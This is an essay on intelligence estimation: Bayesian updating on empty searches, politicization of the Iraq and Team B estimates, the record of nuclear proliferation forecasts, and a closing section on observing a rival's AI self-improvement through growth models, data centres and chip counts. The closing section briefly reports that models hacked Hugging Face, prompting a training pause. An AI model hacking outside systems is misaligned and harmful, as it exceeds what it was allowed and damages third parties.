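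In an invented example, analysts in country A are 80 per cent sure that country B has a secret programme, which is odds of 4:1. Inspectors search B three times and find nothing. Each search would miss a real programme half the time, and would always find nothing if there were no programme. An empty search is therefore half as likely if the programme exists as if it does not, which is a likelihood ratio of one half. Each empty search halves the odds, from 4:1 to 2:1, then 1:1, then 1:2, so the analysts should now be only 33 per cent sure.

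The result depends on how good they think B is at hiding things.

| Chance that a search misses a real programme | Belief before any search | After one empty search | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 80 | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| 90 per cent | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| 100 per cent | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If B is very good at hiding, each empty search lowers the analysts' belief only slightly, but the effect accumulates. If each search had a 90 per cent chance of missing what B had hidden, about 20 empty searches would bring the belief down from 80 to 33 per cent. If the analysts assume that B's concealment is perfect, the likelihood ratio is 1, so inspections cannot help them find out whether they are right, and they will still be 80 per cent sure after a thousand empty searches.

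The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent. If the inspectors look in the same wrong place three times, or B has a spy in their office who warns it each time, the second and third searches add little evidence.

Failing to find a weapons programme can never be a reason to believe more strongly that it exists. If there is no programme, inspectors are certain to find none, and no other explanation can make an empty search more likely than that. Yet in a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote of Iraq's mobile factories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". UNSCOM carried out most of the UN inspections.

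The CIA's sentence is partly right. Empty searches should make analysts more confident that any programme is well hidden, but also less confident that there is one, and the CIA left out the second conclusion. Suppose A's analysts are 80 per cent sure that B has a programme. They think any programme is equally likely to be perfectly hidden or to have a 50 per cent chance of being missed by each search. After three empty searches, they should be 89 per cent sure that any programme B has is perfectly hidden, but only 69 per cent sure that B has one.

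Analysts will abandon such a belief only if they get a different kind of evidence, such as a report from a well-placed spy or proof that the rival is worse at concealment than they thought. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The agencies were not looking for such a source. According to Kerr and colleagues, they collected intelligence to fill in the details of programmes they assumed existed, not to test whether the programmes were continuing. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons. One of them explained that Iraq would never admit this, because doing so would be suicide in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

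## Politicized analysis and how to tell it from honest error

Politicization means bending an intelligence judgment to fit the preferences of policymakers or an agency. It is hard to prove because a sincere analyst and a compliant one may write the same estimate. For example, analysts could have made every mistake in the 2002 estimate on Iraq either honestly or because their government wanted a particular answer.

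### Orders, signals and bias from within

In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which policymakers bully analysts into a conclusion, from indirect politicization. In the indirect kind, policymakers only let analysts know which answer they would like, and that they will reward those who give it and punish those who don't.

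Suppose the defence minister of country A wants to hear that country B has many missiles. He could politicize the estimate directly by ordering his analysts to raise it from 20 to 60. He could also do it indirectly, by sending back every paper with an estimate of 20 and asking for another look. Suppose each honest paper has a one-in-five chance of coming out far too high, and the errors are independent. If the minister stops at the first high figure, he has a 59 per cent chance of getting one within four papers. None of the analysts has lied, and the minister may believe he was only being thorough.

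Intelligence officials can also skew estimates to suit their own views or their service's interests, as the US Air Force may have done with Soviet missiles. More recently, about 50 analysts at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, complained that senior officials had changed their assessments of the Islamic State. According to War on the Rocks, the pressure seems to have come from their superiors in intelligence rather than from policymakers. Many of the analysts believed that intelligence had been falsified, but the Pentagon's inspector general later did not substantiate that charge.

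Policymakers can also exaggerate without politicizing the analysis. If A's analysts write that B probably has 20 missiles, and the minister tells parliament that it certainly has 60, he has misled parliament. But the analysts' estimate is still sound, and A's military planners can still use it.

Asking analysts hard questions is not politicization either. The WMD Commission told President Bush that policymakers should press analysts, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", to explain what they don't know and what else might be true. But indirect pressure also takes the form of questions. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official whom Rovner quotes, says that analysts whose superiors keep asking "What about this?" start to concentrate on what those superiors want to hear. One way to tell the difference is to check whether policymakers question welcome reports as hard as unwelcome ones; A's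 minister, for example, never sent back a high figure.

### Three tests, applied to Iraq

Motives leave little evidence, so it is better to look for signs in the record, such as a judgment that changed without new evidence, caveats that were in the secret text but not the public one, or people who suffered for disagreeing. Each sign is evidence of politicization only to the extent that it is more likely under politicization than under honest error.

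Rovner argues that the judgments on Iraq changed without new evidence. American and British analysts had long suspected that Iraq was keeping some unconventional weapons, but until mid-2002 they were candid about how little they knew. On 1 August the CIA gave senior officials a much more ominous paper, and the October estimate followed. The clearest example is the upper figure of 500 tons for Iraq's chemical stockpile. Rovner says the estimators based it on what Iraq had held before the 1991 war, not on new information.

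It is less clear that pressure caused the other changes. The CIA decided in 2001 that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, so pressure that began in the summer of 2002 cannot explain that opinion. Nearly all of the defector Curveball's reports on biological weapons had arrived by September 2001. The photographs of tanker trucks misled the analysts, but they were new evidence in spring 2002. Most of the estimate therefore rested on evidence that was bad but real, and some of it predated the pressure.

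Congress received the secret estimate on 1 October 2002, and three days later the CIA published a white paper based on it, without the caveats. The white paper dropped phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" and played down the disagreements among the agencies. Without "we judge", a conclusion reads like an observed fact. The need to protect sources can't explain why these phrases were removed, because they reveal nothing about any source. A gap between secret and public texts is usually a sign that someone exaggerated a sound estimate, but this estimate was already unsound, and the CIA itself published the exaggeration.

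In Britain, Tony Blair's government published a dossier that September in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees the country's intelligence assessments. Blair told parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", but it was thin and unreliable. Daniel Pruce, who worked on the government's communications, had suggested in a message that using the committee's name would make the text "more interesting to the media". He also wanted to stress that unsupported assertions came from intelligence. Such messages are better evidence of politicization than missing caveats, because they show what someone was trying to do. But Pruce was trying to persuade the public, and his messages don't show that anyone had changed what the committee believed.

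The evidence on dissenters is mixed. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Energy Department both put their objections into the October estimate, so some disagreement was allowed. Dissent was harder inside the CIA. French intelligence had recruited Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, who reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological factories. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's division chief for Europe, spent months trying to follow this up. When one of his subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters about it, someone reportedly told him that the issue was no longer intelligence but "regime change". This would be damning if true, but it is a single anecdote from one side of an internal quarrel. Looking at how dissenters were treated also misses the most effective kind of pressure, since analysts who expect a penalty may never dissent.

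Rovner adds that politicized agencies are slow to reconsider, because admitting an error would embarrass them and the government. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of a revived weapons programme, yet neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reviewed their assumptions. Their failure to do so is weak evidence of politicization, because analysts who sincerely thought that Iraq could hide anything would also have ignored the inspectors.

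The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists other signs of pressure. Vice President Dick Cheney repeatedly visited the CIA, officials demanded the raw reports, and political appointees at the Pentagon set up their own intelligence operation. The agencies also wrote the estimate unusually fast and with an unusual number of dissents. Carnegie's researchers conclude that the shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Two of their five signs are doubtful. Senators had asked for the estimate shortly before their vote on the war, which explains much of the haste, and the dissents suggest some agencies were resisting any pressure.

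### What the inquiries could examine

Four official inquiries, with quite different mandates, examined parts of this story. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 and again in 2008, and the WMD Commission reported to Bush in 2005. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review in Britain.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it left out | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
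| Senate committee, July 2004 | The agencies' assessments before the war | How officials used them | No evidence that officials pressured analysts to change their judgments |
| Butler review, July 2004 | British intelligence and its use, with a focus on systems and procedures | The conduct of individuals, for the most part | No deliberate distortion, but the dossier made the intelligence seem firmer than it was |
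| WMD Commission, March 2005 | The agencies' assessments | How policymakers used them | No indication that the agencies distorted the evidence |
| Senate committee, June 2008 | Whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence | Whether the intelligence was itself politicized | Statements on weapons mostly matched but left out disagreements; claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not match |

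The 2004 Senate report was unanimous, but three Democrats on the committee added that it gave an incomplete picture of the pressure on analysts. The WMD Commission also tried the broader definition used by the CIA's ombudsman for politicization. That definition covered any "unprofessional manipulation of information and judgments" by intelligence officers, even without pressure from policymakers. The commission still found no politicization, according to an excerpt in its own words on the website for Douglas Feith's book War and Decision. Feith was the Pentagon's head of policy before the war and had a clear interest in this finding.

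Investigators can detect direct pressure by asking analysts about it. They interviewed a great many and found no direct pressure, which is good evidence that it was rare. Interviews are much less useful for detecting indirect pressure, because an analyst who has gradually dropped his doubts without noticing will honestly say that nobody influenced him.

The 2008 inquiry had a different weakness. It compared speeches with intelligence reports, so if officials had persuaded the agencies to exaggerate and then repeated the exaggeration in public, their speeches would have matched the reports. None of the American inquiries fully examined both what policymakers asked for and what analysts then wrote.

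### Did pressure cause the error?

In a policy brief, Rovner (2012) blames the Iraq estimates on a complete collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers. He thinks pressure turned worst-case assumptions into firm conclusions.

Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, disagrees. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he accepts that the political climate discouraged doubt, but does not think it caused the central mistake. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, and American analysts had believed it under President Bill Clinton. Jervis also notes that the administration pressed the CIA harder on the supposed alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda than on weapons, but the CIA's analysts largely refused to endorse the claim of an alliance.

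The al-Qaeda case is a useful comparison because it involved the same policymakers and agency in the same months as the weapons case. It shows that pressure was not enough to make analysts report something they disbelieved. Pressure may still have affected the weapons analysis, where analysts already leaned towards the answer that officials wanted, because it is much easier to make people more certain of a view they already lean towards than to reverse their view.

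Jervis is therefore probably right about why the agencies believed that Iraq had weapons, and Rovner may be right about why they sounded so sure. But layering, which means building new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over their uncertainty, could also have made the analysts overconfident without pressure from policymakers. The case for politicization is strongest for the public documents and weakest for the belief that Iraq had weapons.

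### Team B and the Soviet Union's aims

People who accuse an agency of bias may have a preferred answer too. In 1976 the CIA let outside critics see its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival assessment.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, had proposed the experiment because its members thought the estimates were too complacent. They had some reason to think so, since in 1964 the agencies had forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and Garthoff puts the actual number at 1,371. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted and offered an internal review of past estimates instead. The board's former secretary recalled that this review was so critical that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the experiment.

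Bush approved three outside teams. Two studied missile accuracy and air defences and worked fairly smoothly with the agencies. "Team B" usually means the third, a panel on Soviet objectives led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says openly that the organisers chose members from experts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel had at most twelve weeks.

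In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls asking CIA officials whether his panel should judge between different views or argue for one. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. That is a reasonable instruction for an advocate, but nobody was appointed to judge between the panel's case and the official estimate.

Pipes and his colleagues on Team B argued that the estimates suffered from mirror-imaging. Most American strategists thought nuclear war would be mutual suicide, so they saw deterring an attack as the only sensible use for nuclear weapons. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. According to Team B, they made this mistake because they learned a great deal about Soviet weapons from satellites and listening stations, but very little about Soviet aims. They had to assume some purpose to interpret the weapons, and they unknowingly assumed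 an American one. Pipes compares this to seeing a man buy a knife, which means one thing if he is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. Team B wanted analysts to pay more attention to Soviet military writings, in which it found a belief that a country could fight and win a nuclear war.

The argument about method was good, but mirror-imaging is an odd explanation for the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. Analysts applied American theory to the Soviets and expected them to settle for a few hundred missiles because that was enough for deterrence. They overlooked that the United States also wanted deterrence and had decided to build more than 1,000. Their forecasts would have been much closer if they had simply expected the Soviets to do the same.

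Team B also accused the estimators of politicization. It thought they sometimes played down the Soviet build-up because of its implications for détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, though it did not claim that anyone had ordered them to. Pipes later added that President Richard Nixon's White House had pressed the estimators to stick to technical data, which kept awkward questions about Soviet aims out of the estimates. Senator Gary Hart, by contrast, called the Team B experiment "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

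### Team B's own errors

Later evidence contradicted many of Team B's claims. It thought the Soviets might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was 235. It overestimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles, and it expected a mobile missile defence that the Soviets never fielded. It also saw no sign that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet nuclear forces, but Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and would not raise it again for nine years.

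Team B's worst reasoning was about submarines. The Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect American submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had found no working system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. But one would also expect heavy research spending if the problem were too hard to solve. The CIA later reasoned similarly about Iraq's mobile factories.

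Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate were wrong, which is slightly harsh. The agencies had written that the Soviets had little potential to find submarines in the open ocean within ten years, and Team B could fairly object that this was too confident, given how little the agencies knew about Soviet research. But Team B treated such gaps in knowledge as reasons for alarm much more often than as reasons for doubt.

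### Did Team B change the estimate?

On 5 November 1976 the CIA and Team B met at CIA headquarters. The agency sent junior analysts to argue against Team B's generals and professors, and the analysts did badly. Pipes says that by 2 December the CIA was presenting an estimate that agreed with Team B on all essential points, and he suspects that Bush had intervened. Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect. He says it made some of the CIA's language about Soviet aims more cautious, but that later changes to the figures came from new evidence.

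If Pipes is right, the analysts changed their judgment in less than a month without new evidence, which is one sign of politicization. But analysts may also change their minds because someone has shown them a better way to read the same evidence, which is why outside critics are useful. The change is legitimate if the analysts can state the new argument and would have accepted it from anyone.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that outside review was legitimate and that Team B made some valid technical criticisms. But it found that the panel represented only one segment of opinion, which made the outcome "predetermined". It also complained that details had leaked to the press in a one-sided form. The committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union.

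Two senators on the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that an experiment to find out why estimates had been too low naturally called for people who thought they were too low. He suggested that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. Pipes complains that critics attacked his panel's motives and never asked whether its conclusion was correct. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still praises Team B for exposing mirror-imaging and rivalry between agencies, and says some of these faults persist.

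Pipes is right that a biased person can make a true statement. But most readers of a secret assessment cannot check the evidence and have to decide how far to trust the people who wrote it. If officials choose a panel for its sombre views, it will probably reach a sombre conclusion whether or not the rival is dangerous. Readers then learn almost nothing from the conclusion itself, only from the arguments and evidence behind it. Moynihan's imaginary panel would have had the same problem, even though it would have turned out to be right.

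Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of the two assessments without asking which was accurate, but in 1978 it was too early to tell. Team B had warned that within ten years the Soviets might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge the West's vital interests directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev led a weakening Soviet Union and was making concessions to end the arms race.

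## How often governments overestimate or underestimate rivals' programmes

Historians know a great deal about the estimates of the Soviet bomb, the missile gap and Iraq's weapons, partly because those estimates were wrong. Governments seldom investigate estimates that proved right, so these cases can show how estimates fail but not how often. Suppose country A's analysts write 200 estimates and get 20 of them wrong. If A's parliament investigates only the five worst, anyone who relies on its reports would put the error rate at 100% instead of 10%.

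The selection of cases can also distort whether analysts seem more prone to overestimate or underestimate. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that people remember the states that surprised them by getting nuclear weapons and forget those that surprised them by going without. In March 1993, for example, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear arsenal. Neither intelligence services nor outside experts had expected this, and the services remained suspicious long after international inspectors had finished their work. Believing that a state still has weapons it has given up is an overestimate, but such errors rarely do enough harm to prompt an inquiry.

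Several researchers have therefore tried to score whole sets of estimates. They mostly study nuclear weapons, because governments have declassified many assessments of rivals' nuclear programmes and historians know fairly well which states built the weapons.

### Opposite results

The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass compared how well American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while half of the estimates by continental European services were wrong. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and he called the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons "a major exception".

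Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, applies the method to American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. He counts only complete assessments that a government body wrote for senior decision-makers about how close a country was to having nuclear weapons. He leaves out most day-to-day reports. He also leaves out public statements, because policy may have shaped them. He then compares each assessment with what historians now know about the country's capabilities and intentions at the time.

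Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached almost the opposite result in a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006). They studied 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery later counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery mainly blames politicization, because he thinks existing policy often distorts analysts' conclusions.

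In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) assessed individual judgments instead of whole programmes. He collected close to 200 judgments that American intelligence agencies made from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign states intended to get nuclear weapons, and found that nearly 80 per cent were correct. Miller counted a judgment as correct if the agencies had given an event more than an even chance and it happened, or less than an even chance and it did not.

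American agencies did worse when they forecast how many states would have the bomb. Schneider (2020), in *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation*, finds that they strongly tended to expect too many. When analysts did not know what a state intended, they gave too much weight to what it could build. This tendency disappeared when they had good evidence of the state's intentions.

### Why the studies disagree

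Some of the disagreement comes from the dates. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* gives success rates for each kind of prediction, and readers can use these to calculate the number of errors in each direction.

| Period | Predictions that a state would seek nuclear weapons | Wrong (overestimates) | Predictions that it would not | Wrong (underestimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
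| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |

Overestimates were more than four times as common as underestimates in the 1950s, but from 1960 underestimates were somewhat more common. The later ratio is far below ten to one, but Bollfrass also reports more underestimates than overestimates.

In the 1950s the agencies wrongly ascribed nuclear ambitions to seven countries at least twice each: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. They were also much too confident, as only six of their 14 certain predictions from 1957 and 1958 came true. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 did. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) finds overconfidence similar to that of the 1950s among recent national security officials.

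Miller concludes that the agencies had learned from their early failures. Better satellites probably don't explain the improvement, since the first ones concentrated on other countries' nuclear programmes. The agencies also didn't improve their score by making vaguer judgments. But the 1950s figures come from only 43 judgments in two years, so a few analysts with a mistaken theory could have caused most of the errors.

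The studies also differ in what they count as one case. Suppose country A's analysts report on country B's programme every year for ten years, and their reports are accurate except for one that badly exaggerates it. Bollfrass would score nine correct assessments and one overestimate. A researcher who gives each programme a single verdict might record only that A overestimated B's programme, particularly if the exaggerated report led to a crisis.

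Montgomery and Mount also looked only at states that seem to have tried to get the bomb. Most states never try, and in a wider sample analysts would be marked correct for saying so. If five countries out of 100 have secret programmes, an agency that always reports "no programme" will be right in 95 per cent of cases, but its reports will be useless and all its errors will be underestimates. A high score with many underestimates may therefore partly reflect how rare nuclear programmes are.

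A useful test of the American record is to compare it with a rule that requires no analysis, which is to predict in every case that the state will not seek nuclear weapons. The agencies did worse than this rule in 1957 and 1958, when they were right 49 per cent of the time and the rule would have been right 58 per cent of the time. They did better than the rule from 1960 to 1966, when they were right 87 per cent of the time and it would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

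An agency can also expect too many nuclear states and still miss a real one. In the same years that American analysts suspected Belgium and Canada, they were late to detect Israel's nuclear programme. The government's atomic intelligence committee completed a review of that failure in January 1961.

Some forecasts may have proved wrong because governments acted on them. In the mid-1960s, American defence planners expected nuclear weapons to spread widely within a decade. Schneider argues that such predictions prompted policymakers to strengthen the treaties and controls against proliferation. If those measures worked, the forecasts were sounder than they now look.

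### What a correct score can hide

In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded its first nuclear device five years and four months later. Bollfrass observes that the forecast was literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would not have felt well informed.

An agency can also avoid errors by making few definite claims. West Germany's foreign intelligence service had good technical information and human sources on India, but it passed on what it collected without much analysis, so it could seldom be wrong. Miller had to leave out 54 American judgments, about a fifth of the total, because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. Those judgments don't count for or against the agencies, although policymakers still had to interpret them.

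Whether analysts assessed Argentina's nuclear programme correctly depends on whether they are judged on its intentions or its facilities. In 1978 Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. British analysts wrote in May 1979 that they had no evidence that its government intended to start a weapons programme. They were probably right about its intentions, but they did not know about the plant. The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981, but had not mentioned it in earlier assessments. Argentina announced the plant in November 1983. In July 1984 American agencies overestimated the nuclear programme because they failed to notice that Argentina had abandoned much of it. Historians still disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb, so any judgement of how well analysts read its intentions is provisional.

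New evidence can also change whether an estimate counts as too high or too low. According to Koch, Montgomery doubted in 2010 the American claim that North Korea had a developed uranium enrichment programme. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. The analysts of 2002 may still have exaggerated how far the work had got, but their claim is no longer a clear overestimate.

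### The fear of a German bomb

None of these studies gives much weight to the Second World War, when the stakes were highest. German scientists had made important advances in nuclear fission in the late 1930s, and Germany then captured laboratories and materials across Europe. Many American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942 they persuaded the US government to set up its first scientific intelligence programme, which General Groves took over the following year.

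The Allies also acted against Germany's nuclear programme. In December 1942 American scientists drew up a plan to kidnap Werner Heisenberg. Commandos raided Norway's heavy-water plant and stocks three times, and 140 American bombers also attacked them. The Alsos Mission, a group of soldiers and scientists, followed the invading armies to find Germany's physicists. By the spring of 1945 it had convincing evidence that the physicists were still doing basic research.

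Joshua Rovner, writing in Jackson and colleagues, says that Groves and other senior officials had repeatedly played down earlier information that Germany had no significant programme. Rovner finds this understandable, because the United States lost little by preparing for a German bomb that did not exist, whereas missing a real one could have been catastrophic. That difference in risk was a good reason to build the American bomb quickly, but a weaker reason to discount the evidence.

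Groves admired German science and overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb, but he thought little of Soviet industry and underestimated Soviet progress. Both countries hid their work, and he seems to have filled the large gaps in the evidence with his opinion of each rival. The German case therefore also makes the error of 1949 look less like a general failure to understand nuclear science.

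### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later the Americans, the British and the Soviets signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, officially part of the civilian pharmaceutical industry, did much of the work.

Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some respected American scientists found plausible. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, but the West learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected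 to Britain in 1989.

Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans had hidden their biological weapons programme rather than ended it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he had believed this until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found that they no longer did such work. This overestimate may have been a case of mirror-imaging, in which officials who were secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention assumed that the Americans were too.

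Biological weapons programmes are especially easy to misjudge because the same laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines. As a result, Western analysts mistook a real Soviet weapons programme for mostly civilian research, while Soviet officials mistook Western civilian and defensive research for a weapons programme.

### Which features went with which error

Some features of a programme make errors more likely without determining whether agencies will overestimate or underestimate it. *The Half-Lives of Others*, Bollfrass's wider study, finds that agencies had particular difficulty with programmes that had advanced infrastructure, imported key technology or lacked international safeguards. Analysts can track imports by watching the suppliers, but this does not always prevent errors. According to Good Authority, American and British intelligence had watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q.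 Khan buying equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Inspectors helped even when they checked only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide.

Other features went more often with one kind of error, though the evidence is often no more than a few cases.

| Feature | Usual error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The state could build a weapon, but analysts did not know whether it wanted to | Overestimate | Canada, Sweden and others in the 1950s |
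| The state had secretly or unexpectedly given up its weapons | Overestimate | Iraq after 1991, South Africa, American biological weapons |
| Analysts admired the rival's science | Overestimate | Germany's atomic project |
| Analysts thought the rival backward | Underestimate | The first Soviet atomic bomb |
| The state hid important work in secret or civilian plants | Underestimate | Argentina before 1983, Soviet biological weapons |

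India doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. A few days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American agencies judged that India would more likely than not decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought it could have about a dozen by 1970, but India did not have that many for another two decades. Bollfrass finds that the expectation of an arms race contributed to overestimates like this one. But it later contributed to underestimates too, because analysts looked for a Chinese or Pakistani threat that would push India to act, and so missed its preparations for the 1974 test.

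The analysts also assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, although India had openly said that it did not think a peaceful nuclear explosion would break the agreement. British analysts considered that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but they removed this judgment before sharing their assessment with allies. After the test, analysts overestimated how eager India was for an arsenal.

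The same reversal followed other surprises. The agencies underestimated the Soviet bomb in 1949 and, according to Garthoff, overestimated the Soviet stockpile the next year. Analysts missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and later overestimated what was left. An agency's last embarrassing mistake may therefore predict the direction of its next one better than its long-run average error does.

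The sample behind all these patterns is weak. Only about 25 states have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and judgments about the same state are not independent. Miller scores 20 judgments about West Germany and 20 about Japan, so one wrong idea about either government could produce many errors. The Americans and British shared much of their intelligence on India, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Many of the states studied were allies of the United States, and most were much weaker than it.

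There are far fewer cases of one great power judging another's secret programme. The Americans overestimated Germany's atomic project and the Soviet Union's heavy bombers and intercontinental missiles. They underestimated the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, medium-range missiles and biological weapons. These six cases split evenly and five concern the Soviet Union, so they do not justify expecting overestimates more than underestimates, or the reverse.

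## What can and cannot be observed of a rival's AI self-improvement

Past intelligence estimates show no consistent bias to correct for, so a government would have to judge a rival's AI programme mainly on evidence about that programme. It would want to know how good the rival's software is, how much of the research is already done by AI systems, and whether each improvement makes the next one come faster. The last of these determines whether the self-improvement is runaway, and is the hardest to learn from outside.

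### A model of self-improvement

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips, and let A be the level of its software, so that doubling A doubles the useful work those chips do. How fast A grows depends partly on research effort, and k measures the return to that effort. If k is 1, doubling the effort makes A grow twice as fast, and if k is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast. Growth also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which b measures. If b is 0, constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, it raises A by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

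Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, or better ones, so research effort grows in proportion to A. The speed of improvement is then

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − b + k)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(k − b), which rises as A rises only if k is greater than b.

The economist Charles Jones published the original version of this model in 1995, for innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have got harder to find so quickly that steady progress has needed more and more research. In the model, AI systems could do all the research and each doubling could still take longer than the last. An intelligence explosion therefore need not follow once a machine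 can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

The table compares two developers. For both, b is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, but they get slightly different returns from research.

| | k = 0.8 (slowing) | k = 1.2 (runaway) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of A | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
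| Third doubling | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| A after two years | 3.7 times the start | 4.5 times the start |
| A after five years | 16 times the start | 183 times the start |

After two years the runaway developer's software is only about a fifth better than the other's, and an outsider would need very good measurements to notice the difference. After five years it is more than ten times better. Taken literally, the runaway path reaches infinity in less than eight years. Something would have to stop it before then, but the software could improve a great deal first.

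An outsider who detected shorter doubling times could still misinterpret them, because the acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two stages, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Progress may speed up at first, but even if the second stage eventually needs no compute, training will still need half the original amount.

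### Data centres, chips and staff

A large data centre is the easiest part of an AI programme to observe. Like the missile complexes that satellites photographed in 1961, it takes a long time to build and is too big to hide. It also needs a power supply and extensive cooling equipment. Plans are less reliable evidence, because local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

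A site's power supply limits the number of chips it can run. Suppose country A's satellites show that a site in country B has a supply of 300 megawatts. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, B can run at most 150,000 chips there. But B may have filled only half the building, and it may use anywhere from a tenth to two-thirds of its chips for AI research and the rest to serve customers. So A knows the upper limit fairly well, but the number of chips doing research could be anywhere from 7,500 to 100,000.

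The building also looks much the same whatever the research chips are doing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If a rival paused its training and used the chips for other work, satellite images would probably not show it.

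Analysts can also count chips through the records of the few companies that make them. The world's stock has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Such a count will miss chips that a rival smuggles in or rents abroad, and will be inflated by chips sitting unused in a warehouse. Estimates of how much compute a particular model used are less reliable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. For 2022 to 2024, the plausible range is 1.5 to 11.8, because the figures for the biggest runs are mostly informal guesses, even though most of the companies concerned were not trying to hide a weapons programme.

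A government that knew exactly how many chips a rival had still could not tell whether the rival's AI self-improvement was runaway, because runaway self-improvement by definition needs no additional chips. The government might be able to tell how far the process could go. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop improving a developer's models once it lacks the compute to exploit them. In that case, a government could worry less about a rival with few chips. If algorithms help equally at every scale, the rival could go much further. Past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, which suggests that the truth is somewhere between these two cases.

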